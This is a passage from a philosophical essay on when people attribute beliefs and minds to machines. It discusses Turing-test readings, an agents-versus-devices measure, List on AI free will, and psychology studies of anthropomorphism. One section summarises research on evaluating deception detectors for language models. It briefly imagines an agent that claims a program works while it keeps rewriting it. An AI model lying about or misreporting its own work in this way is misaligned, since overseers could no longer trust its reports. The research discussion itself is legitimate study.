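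But the comparison with colour is weak here. A physicist who knows why a tomato reflects red light still sees it as red, so the theory of colour doesn't need to exclude physicists. Turing, however, thought that learning a machine's rules changed how intelligent it seemed. Excluding experts therefore decides in advance whose response counts, and we need a reason to prefer the response of the person who knows less. An average interrogator may also be gullible. Proudfoot raises this objection against people who treat the game as a test of behaviour, but it is just as awkward for her own reading, on which fooling a gullible interrogator would make a machine intelligent rather than merely suggest that it was.

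James Moor gave the game a more modest role. According to Proudfoot, he thought passing it would be good evidence of thinking, just as other people's actions are evidence that they think. She rejects this as an account of what Turing meant, because Turing agreed that nobody playing the game may look at the computer's methods. Moor's view could still be the better view of intelligence.

### Agent or device?

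Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried to measure how much sense it makes to call a system an agent. They compare two hypotheses about its behaviour. A device responds to its inputs according to some fixed pattern, while an agent does what will achieve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If both hypotheses are equally likely at first, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

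Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons. Described as a device, its next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it. The table gives the results for four paths. The middle columns show minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better fit.

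| Path | Device | Agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Almost 1 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the second path, the calculation is

e^(−11.31) / [e^(−11.31) + e^(−18.16)] = 1 / [1 + e^(−6.85)] ≈ 0.999

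Neither hypothesis fits the data in the last row well, although the row looks like good evidence that the triangle is a device. Assuming that all four directions were equally likely every time would give a score of 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than both. The formula only shows which of the two hypotheses fits better, not whether either fits well.

The answer also depends on which kinds of agent we allow. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a path headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. An agent with a single fixed goal fit this path much worse than a device did (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better). When they allowed agents to change goals, the agent's score fell to 30.3, a much better fit than the device's.

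Even the most trivial agent can be given a goal that fits, as the theorem about adding programs and lecterns showed, so the measure is useful because it compares that goal with a description of the system as a device. We could say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at the other extreme from the stone. It plays well even without searching ahead, and we can state its goal in one line, "it wants to win at Go", whereas describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers.

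That line is short partly because the observer has to work out which moves are good. As a rough calculation, suppose an observer can narrow thirty legal moves down to three, and the program plays one of the three 90% of the time. Recording a game of forty moves then takes about 95 bits, compared with about 196 if we know nothing about the player. The program itself predicts every move, so the record needs no further bits, but writing out the program might take a million. After about 10,500 games, the program becomes the shorter description. If only length matters, anyone who watches for long enough will conclude that the machine is a device.

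One way to avoid this is to count calculation time as well as length. Orseau and colleagues discuss a measure of this kind, but warn that it could make almost everything look like an agent, because their agent hypothesis doesn't count the time spent planning. They suggest compensating by giving complicated goals a lower initial probability. They also allow the initial probabilities to depend on the observer's computing power and knowledge, so Nozick's Martians could apply the same formula to the same stockbroker and get a different answer from ours.

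### Networks whose numbers anyone can read

A language model predicts the next piece of a text using a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Anyone with a copy can read all of these numbers, as one can read every cell in Life, and the arithmetic that combines them is known. Running the copy is also far easier than running the Life computer by hand. It answers in seconds, and it gives the same answer if the input and the random choices are the same.

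But this predicts only one answer. Predicting how the model will treat thousands of people, whose questions nobody has written yet, requires a description that covers them all. The numbers contain that information only in the way the starting grid contains the chess game.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it really is one, especially if we can't explain it well otherwise. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. List thinks that Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. On List's view, the Martians who don't need to attribute beliefs to us lack one kind of evidence that we are agents, but this doesn't change whether we are.

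He compares the inference to the way physicists accept gravity because it explains what they observe. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. The earth pulls on every part of the moon, but we simplify the calculation by treating the force as if it acted at a single point. Gravity makes things happen, whereas a centre of gravity summarises what many small forces do together. If beliefs are like centres of gravity, the success of belief talk shows that the summary is good, and nobody should expect to find anything more.

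According to List, a system has free will if it is an agent, it has alternatives to choose from, and its intentions make the difference to what it does. He doesn't require it to be unpredictable. List's friends know that he will order a drink without alcohol, but he still chooses it. Turing's second observer, by contrast, loses interest in a machine's intelligence once he can predict what the machine will do.

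List also does not think that a fixed rule removes the alternatives. In Life, each state of the whole grid has only one possible next state. But the same chess position could occur on grids that differ in other ways, such as in what the program has stored from earlier moves, and those differences might lead to different moves. Someone who describes the machine only in terms of chess can therefore say that several moves are open to it.

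List nevertheless denies free will to a chess computer, because we could describe it as a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice. He admits in a footnote that this description may still involve choice if we have to define the rule by what the computer is trying to maximise. The alternative would be to list the result for each of the more than 10^40 positions in chess.

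He adds that an AI system could qualify if it were so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals was practically infeasible. This makes opacity part of the evidence for agency. But feasibility depends on the observer, and the Martians can feasibly explain us without beliefs. If that gives them no reason to conclude that we aren't agents, then our failure to explain a network without beliefs and goals is only weak evidence that it is an agent. List would do better to rely, as Dennett does, on what the Martians miss than on what we find difficult to explain.

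### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Critics object that language models can't have beliefs because their answers vary with who is asking and how the question is worded. On this view, a model only produces text that statistically fits its input. List reports Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that training could produce beliefs as a by-product, since an accurate picture of the world helps in predicting text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units in language models that reliably tracked places and dates. Whether this information works as a belief depends on how consistently it guides what the models do.

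Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind looked at this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) because nobody can say that a model is lying without knowing what it believes. They use Dennett's approach to belief and find it useful every day. For example, a programmer who notices that Gemini, Google's model, wrongly believes he is using a particular software tool can correct it in the next prompt and expect better code.

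They also conclude that the beliefs of language models depend far more on context than those of people or animals. In one experiment, they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. It kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. In other tests they gave it an invented role, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. When they told it to stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it nearly always said that it was Gemini. It also didn't persist in claiming to be Qwen when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen.

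Smith and colleagues suggest that the first instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the others only prompted it to play a role. They considered whether it was simply obeying its instructions, but thought the difference between "you are" and "pretend you are" counted against this. The comparison with people and animals rests on argument, since they ran no such test on either. The models they tested date from 2025.

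Unstable beliefs may still be beliefs. Christiano was willing to ascribe two sets of beliefs to a program that answers differently in Spanish and English, and one could do the same for Gemini with and without the instruction about Qwen. But if an observer needed a new set for every prompt, he would only be listing the answers one by one, and by Dennett's test there would be no pattern. There would be a pattern if a rule connected prompts with beliefs. The experiments hint that a model may adopt a claim it finds credible and otherwise just act it out, because Gemini also rated the claim that it was Qwen as a far more plausible instruction than the invented roles.

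It is also hard to tell what a language model wants. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out from its actions what it believes. With a model, we are uncertain about both the goal and the belief, as a player was when facing a chess engine that might have been imitating a timid human. A chatbot's only actions are its words, so if it contradicts itself, we have no other behavior to show which statement it believed. Smith and colleagues think that models that can act in more ways may be easier to interpret. For example, if an agent says that a program works but keeps rewriting it, an observer has a reason to doubt what it said.

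## What makes people attribute minds to gadgets, robots and chatbots

Programmers ask what Gemini believes because the answer helps them correct its mistakes. The reader who objected to Christiano's examples thought people talk this way instead because they don't understand how the machine works. If so, they should attribute less of a mind to it after someone explains it to them.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that kept up a conversation by looking for keywords in what a person typed and turning the person's own words into a question or remark. He wrote that once somebody explains how such a program works in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away" and only a collection of understandable procedures remains. Turing had said much the same about finding out a machine's rules.

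Ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum told a story that suggests the opposite. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months. After typing a few remarks to it, she asked him to leave the room. She must have known it was only a program, though perhaps not how simple its method was.

### Ignorance, loneliness and the wish for control

The idea that ignorance makes people see minds is much older than computers. David Hume, explaining religion, wrote in 1757 that people living in "absolute ignorance of causes", and anxious about their future, soon credited those causes with "thought and reason and passion". His explanation therefore involves a strong desire to know what will happen, as well as ignorance.

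In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people attribute human characteristics to things that aren't human. They expect people to do so more when knowledge about human beings comes easily to mind and seems to fit, as it might with a robot that has a face. They also expect it when people want to explain and predict what a thing does, and when people lack company. The theory gives an important place to the wish to control, predict and understand one's surroundings, which psychologists call "effectance motivation". *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter on the theory, traces the term to a work of 1959.

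*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier studies in which lonely people were readier to attribute human qualities to pets and gadgets. Loneliness has nothing to do with opacity, since a gadget doesn't become harder to understand when its owner becomes lonely.

In the theory, opacity matters mainly through people's wish to understand what a device is doing. Most people have little idea how their refrigerator works, yet have never wondered what it wants. They may start to wonder if it begins switching itself off at night.

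The theory is also compatible with Weizenbaum's prediction. Waytz and colleagues say in a footnote that if a thing brings a more suitable concept to mind, people may use that concept to make sense of it instead. Explaining a machine should therefore reduce talk of minds if the explanation gives people a better way to understand what the machine does.

### Computers that crash and gadgets that choose

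Waytz and colleagues tested the role of understanding and control in six studies. They first asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how much the computers seemed to "have a mind of their own". Students who reported more trouble tended to see more of a mind in their computers (a correlation of 0.52). Another 63 students were asked how much their computers behaved as if they had beliefs and desires, and their answers also correlated with trouble, at 0.34.

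People say that a shopping trolley has a mind of its own when it won't go straight, so the 49 students may have answered nearly the same question twice. The question about beliefs and desires avoids the idiom and had a lower correlation, but with so few students the difference could easily be chance. Waytz and colleagues add that unreliable computers may be associated with other factors, such as owners who know less about computers. If owners' lack of knowledge explained the correlation, that would favour the opacity explanation, but a survey like this can't establish whether it does.

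To test whether unpredictability was the cause, the researchers described 30 gadgets to 32 people. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program Clocky to run away when they pressed the snooze button or to jump on top of them. Others read only that it would do one or the other. Each participant read the programmable version of 15 gadgets and the unpredictable version of the other 15, and every gadget appeared in both versions across participants.

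Participants then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will and consciousness, and how far it experienced emotions, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They were instructed to answer literally. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. Participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't simply rating gadgets they liked higher on everything.

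Waytz and colleagues checked whether the word "unpredictable" had simply made people think of human beings. They asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement.

The gadget study varied how predictable the gadgets were and how much control people had over them. Participants learned the rule by which each gadget operated, but not how it worked inside. For example, one gadget was a toaster that marked cloudy weather by printing either the word "cloudy" or a picture of a cloud on the toast. In one version the owner could choose between these, and in the other the choice was unpredictable, but neither version described the toaster's electronics.

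The two versions of Clocky also differed in that the owner decides what the programmable one will do, while the other seems to decide for itself. That difference might be enough to make "a mind of its own" sound fitting.

The random theorem prover could help separate the effect of unpredictability from the effect of not knowing the mechanism, because its next step is unpredictable even to someone who has read the whole program. Researchers could show one group its four steps and another group a version that tries the lines in order, then ask both groups for the same ratings. If the random version scored higher, unpredictability would be having an effect even on people who knew how the program worked.

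### Gadgets in a brain scanner

People who say that a clock has intentions may not mean it. To test this, Waytz and colleagues repeated the gadget study with 23 people in a brain scanner. Before the scan, participants learned which gadgets were unpredictable, until they could pass a quiz without a mistake. In the scanner they rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, this time from 1 to 5. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.73 and the predictable ones 1.58.

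The researchers compared brain activity during the two sets of ratings. Only one area was more active for the unpredictable gadgets. It lies low at the front of the brain, near the midline, and many other studies have linked it to thinking about people's minds. Areas linked to seeing living things move, or to unpredictability, showed no such difference. The researchers concluded that perceiving a gadget as having a mind of its own "may not be mere metaphor".

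This is weak evidence about what the participants were thinking. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that the same brain area is also involved in other activities, such as processing rewards and monitoring outcomes. Even if the participants were thinking about minds, they may not have believed that those minds existed. People reading a novel think about the characters' motives without believing that the characters are real.

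The difference in ratings was much larger than in the original gadget study, but the participants had just memorised which gadgets were unpredictable, and the only question used the idiom "a mind of its own". Four of the 23 participants gave every gadget the lowest rating.

### A robot that answered at random

The gadget studies relied on written descriptions. In the next study, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions of their own. They didn't know that its answers were random. Asimo said "yes" five times to some visitors, eight times to others and twice to the rest.

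Visitors attributed more of a mind to Asimo when it said "yes" and "no" equally often than visitors in the other two groups combined. Their average rating was 1.87 on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.57 when it mostly said "yes" and 1.26 when it mostly said "no". The difference between the even mixture and mostly "yes" could be due to chance.

The researchers also asked visitors how well they understood Asimo's thought process. The answers were about the same in every group and had almost no relation to how predictable Asimo seemed (a correlation of 0.04). Waytz and colleagues suggest that some visitors may have taken this as a question about the robot's software. If they did, visitors who saw more of a mind in Asimo didn't think they understood its software any less. But with only 55 visitors, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

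Another explanation for the ratings is that visitors may have been responding to an apparent sign of thought, as they might with a person. A robot that says "no" to nearly everything doesn't appear to be listening. One whose answers vary from question to question seems to consider each of them, even if a random number generator produces the variation. On this explanation, unpredictability mattered only because it looked like a sign of thought.

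### Paid to predict

If people attribute minds in order to predict things, they should do it more when prediction matters to them. Waytz and colleagues showed 63 people six short videos of a robot called R1 and stopped each one before the end. In one video a person struck the robot, and a caption said it would either strike back or retract. Some participants only read the captions. Others had to predict what R1 would do, and knew they would earn a dollar for each correct answer.

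People who had to predict the robot R1's behavior rated its mind at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 for those who only watched. Both groups had seen R1 do the same things and knew equally little about how it worked, so opacity can't explain the difference. Dennett would expect this result, because the intentional stance is a strategy for prediction and people have more reason to use it when they need to predict something.

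But people who had to predict also rated R1 somewhat higher on qualities such as efficiency and durability. This increase was not statistically reliable on its own, but it wasn't reliably smaller than the increase for mental qualities either. Paying attention to the robot may have raised their opinion of it in general.

The table puts the ratings from these four experiments on a common scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 (the highest possible rating).

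| Machine | Condition | Average rating | On a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gadgets, from descriptions | Predictable | 1.69 of 7 | 12 |
| | Unpredictable | 2.02 of 7 | 17 |
| Gadgets, in the scanner | Predictable | 1.58 of 5 | 15 |
| | Unpredictable | 2.73 of 5 | 43 |
| Asimo | Mostly "no" | 1.26 of 5 | 7 |
| | Mostly "yes" | 1.57 of 5 | 14 |
| | Half and half | 1.87 of 5 | 22 |
| R1 | Participants only watched | 1.65 of 7 | 11 |
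| | Participants had to predict | 2.20 of 7 | 20 |

Except in the scanner study, every average rating lies in the bottom quarter of the scale. Unpredictability and the wish to predict raised the ratings, but most participants still thought these machines had little or no mind.

### Feeling able to predict

The last of the six studies tested whether seeing a mind in something makes it seem easier to predict. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, the robot Kismet, the alarm clock Clocky and moving geometric shapes. They were told to get inside the minds of two of these and think about them as they would about people. For the other two, they were told to stay detached and describe only what they could see. They then rated how well they understood each one and could predict what it would do next.

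Participants felt slightly better able to understand and predict things when they had imagined those things as having minds. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary.

Nobody checked whether the participants' predictions were accurate. People can feel that they understand something when they don't, as Kasparov's team did with Deep Blue's random move. The instructions may also have mattered, since describing a puppy without mentioning what it wants takes effort, and that effort alone may make a person feel less able to say what the puppy will do next.

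The moving shapes resembled those in a film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944. As Waytz and colleagues report, Heider later wrote that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" to someone who sees only movements but has a unified structure for someone who sees motives. The shapes have no insides, so the viewer can't be ignorant of any hidden machinery. The viewer may still not know why the animator moved them that way. But if the animator wanted the shapes to look like characters, he would have moved them as characters move, and talk of motives would describe the film quite well.

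### Explaining a language model

None of these studies explained to participants how a machine works. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing Weizenbaum's prediction. In November 2024 the researchers recruited 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained, with an example, that they produce text by predicting the next word. A second group's video presented them as tools and suggested uses for them. A third group's video presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". The fourth group saw no video.

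Everyone then rated how capable language models were of 40 things, such as reasoning, having intentions and getting hungry, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("highly capable").

| Video | All 40 items | Items about thinking and perceiving |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.89 | 4.58 |
| Machine | 2.80 | 4.54 |
| Tool | 2.90 | 4.55 |
| Companion | 3.37 | 5.05 |

The people who had heard how a language model works gave almost the same ratings as those who had heard nothing. Based on Chen and colleagues' standard errors, the true effect of the machine video probably lies between a fall of 0.28 points and a rise of 0.10. A small effect is still possible, but the result counts against the idea that explaining how a machine works dispels the impression that it has a mind. Ratings for items such as hunger were already near 1 and had little room to fall, but ratings for thinking and perceiving could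 have fallen much further and hardly changed.

The machine video did change other answers, so people had evidently absorbed some of it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the experiment, reports that those who watched it felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video, and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted.

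The companion video had a much larger effect. It mentioned five of the 40 capacities, including having a personality and understanding how others feel. Ratings of the other 35 also rose, from 2.66 without a video to 3.05, so viewers were not only repeating what they had just heard. Viewers of the companion video knew less about the mechanism than viewers of the machine video, but no less than people who saw no video, so a difference in opacity doesn't explain why their ratings were higher.

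The opacity explanation could survive this result if the video removed the wrong kind of opacity. Weizenbaum was thinking of programs like ELIZA, whose rules let a person work out the next reply with pencil and paper. Someone who learns that a language model predicts the next word knows something about the mechanism, but he still can't calculate what the model will say, and nobody can tell him what most of its numbers represent. The video therefore didn't give people a better way to make sense of the machine, which they may need before they stop attributing a mind to it.

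Explanations can change people's opinion of a system, as they did with the husky and wolf classifier. But the students in that study were judging whether the classifier worked, and nobody asked them whether it had a mind.

### After using the answers

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025, using ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary language model called Theta. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. The researchers wrote Theta's replies so that half gave the wrong answer and half contradicted themselves.

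Some participants rated the capacities of language models before they saw Theta's replies, and others afterwards. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta rated abilities such as reasoning and remembering lower, at 5.41 compared with 5.83. The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. There was no clear difference across all the groups together, so this result needs repeating.

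This contrasts with the survey of students, who saw more of a mind in computers that often went wrong, but the ratings were different. Failure may make people see a machine as more obstinate and less intelligent. For example, a computer that won't print seems to have a will, and a chatbot that contradicts itself seems not to be thinking properly.

In one situation, when Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video were less likely than others to give the same answer as Theta. They had apparently learned to be more careful with a faulty reply without changing their view of what language models can do.

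### A model that "considers" the groundwater

Engineers often use mental words in their explanations. *Mindful Explanations* (Hindennach, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with and without such words. Participants read about an AI model that manages potato fields for a farming company. The model uses a new fertiliser, which pollutes the groundwater and makes many people ill.

One version of the story did not explain the model. Another said that the model "can make decisions" and, after mentioning the pollution, that "the model considers this". A more mechanical version said that the model takes agricultural data as input and calculates which fertiliser will give the largest harvest, and that the information about pollution influences its output. Two others described a robot called Jarvis that either knew or did not know about the pollution. After excluding people who failed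 attention checks, the researchers had 199 participants.

People who read that the model "considers" the pollution rated it as more aware of the possible outcome than people who read no explanation, by 0.84 standard deviations. The typical reader of the "considers" explanation gave a higher rating than about 80% of those who read none. People who read the mechanical explanation gave ratings 0.23 standard deviations higher than those who read none, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.20 lower to 0.67 higher.

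Readers may just have believed what the story told them. "The model considers this" comes close to saying that the model is aware of the pollution. In the Jarvis versions, saying that he did not know about the pollution lowered ratings of his awareness by 2.7 standard deviations, which shows how far readers will go along with a story. The mechanical version also said that information about the pollution influenced the model, and some readers could reasonably have taken that as a kind of awareness. The study therefore tested the effect of wording as much as the effect of knowledge.

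Still, in the second experiment, people who heard how a system works attributed about as much mind to it as people who heard nothing. Both explanations were short, and most participants in both experiments were members of the general public. Years of technical training might reduce the tendency more. Waytz and colleagues cite research in which young children reason about animals as if they were people, and do so less as they learn more about animals, though children also change in many other ways as they grow up.

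Experts also describe AI systems in mental terms. Hindennach and colleagues searched 3,533 research articles on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, and found that mental verbs were common in the nearly 13,000 sentences with a model or algorithm as the subject. Some of these verbs, such as "learn" and "predict", are ordinary technical terms in the field and so are weak evidence of anyone's attitude. But researchers also wrote that models "consider" things and "make decisions". These researchers explain such systems for a living, so knowing how a system works does not seem to stop people from using this language.

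### Knowing things without holding beliefs

Most of the ratings so far mix different kinds of mental state. In the gadget study, a single score combined intentions, consciousness and emotions, and participants didn't rate beliefs. The intentional stance doesn't require attributing emotions, since someone can expect a chess engine to defend its queen without supposing it feels alarmed.

People distinguish between thinking, emotions and bodily states when researchers ask about them separately. In the longer account of their first experiment, Chen and colleagues grouped the 40 capacities by which ones people tended to rate alike. Language models averaged 4.60 for thinking and related abilities, 1.75 for emotions and 1.12 for bodily states such as tiredness. The companion video, which likened a chatbot to a caring friend, raised the first two averages by about half a point each, which still left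 emotions at only 2.15, and it did not change the average for bodily states.

People who had seen no video thought language models less capable of "holding beliefs" than of knowing things, although philosophers usually take knowing something to involve believing it. They probably understood "holding beliefs" as having convictions, such as a belief in democracy. An earlier study, whose categories the shorter account uses, had grouped the phrase with pride and embarrassment instead of with remembering and knowing. People surveyed about whether chatbots have beliefs may therefore understand the word differently from Dennett and Christiano.

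The distinction also matters for how people treat a machine. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 people rated the mental capacities of a language model, then made a series of decisions they could revise after hearing its advice. People who attributed more intelligence to the model were much more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more experience to it, meaning emotions and consciousness, were if anything less likely to. These correlations fit the idea that people rely on a system because of what they think it knows, whether or not they think it feels anything, but people who trust a model for some other reason may call it intelligent as a result.

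### Do people mean it?

Waytz and colleagues mention a survey in which 79% of people said they scolded their computers and 73% said they cursed at them. Few of them can have thought the computer would feel remorse. If we counted every such remark as a sincere opinion, we would wrongly conclude that most people believe computers have feelings.

Results from questionnaires that require a literal answer look very different. The average of 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets could come from half the participants answering 1 throughout and the other half answering about 3. The spread of the scores is consistent with something like this, but not with a few firm believers giving every gadget a 7 and everyone else giving a 1. An answer of 3 is hard to interpret. It might mean that the participant thinks the gadget has a little bit of a mind, isn't sure, or considers "mind of its own" a fair description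 when taken figuratively.

You can't tell from a person's predictions which of these they mean, because, as Dennett said of the chess player, the calculation is the same either way. Hindennach and colleagues think that authors who write "the model considers" and specialists who read it probably understand the phrase as a figure of speech. They worry more that other readers may take it literally.

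Moral judgements may be a better clue to whether people mean such descriptions literally, since it makes little sense to blame something that has a mind only as a figure of speech. According to Waytz and colleagues, people who generally attribute more human qualities to things also think it more wrong to harm a computer, a motorcycle or a bed of flowers. Hindennach and colleagues asked how responsible the farming model was for the pollution, and the three versions of the story produced similar answers. When asked again after learning that the experts who built the model knew about the side effects, most people held the model less responsible. Those who had read that it "considers" the pollution did not, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

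Even this doesn't show that participants thought the model had a mind, since people also say that a storm was responsible for damage to a roof. To find out whether participants meant more than that, researchers could ask them whether the model deserved punishment or owed an apology to the people it had made ill.
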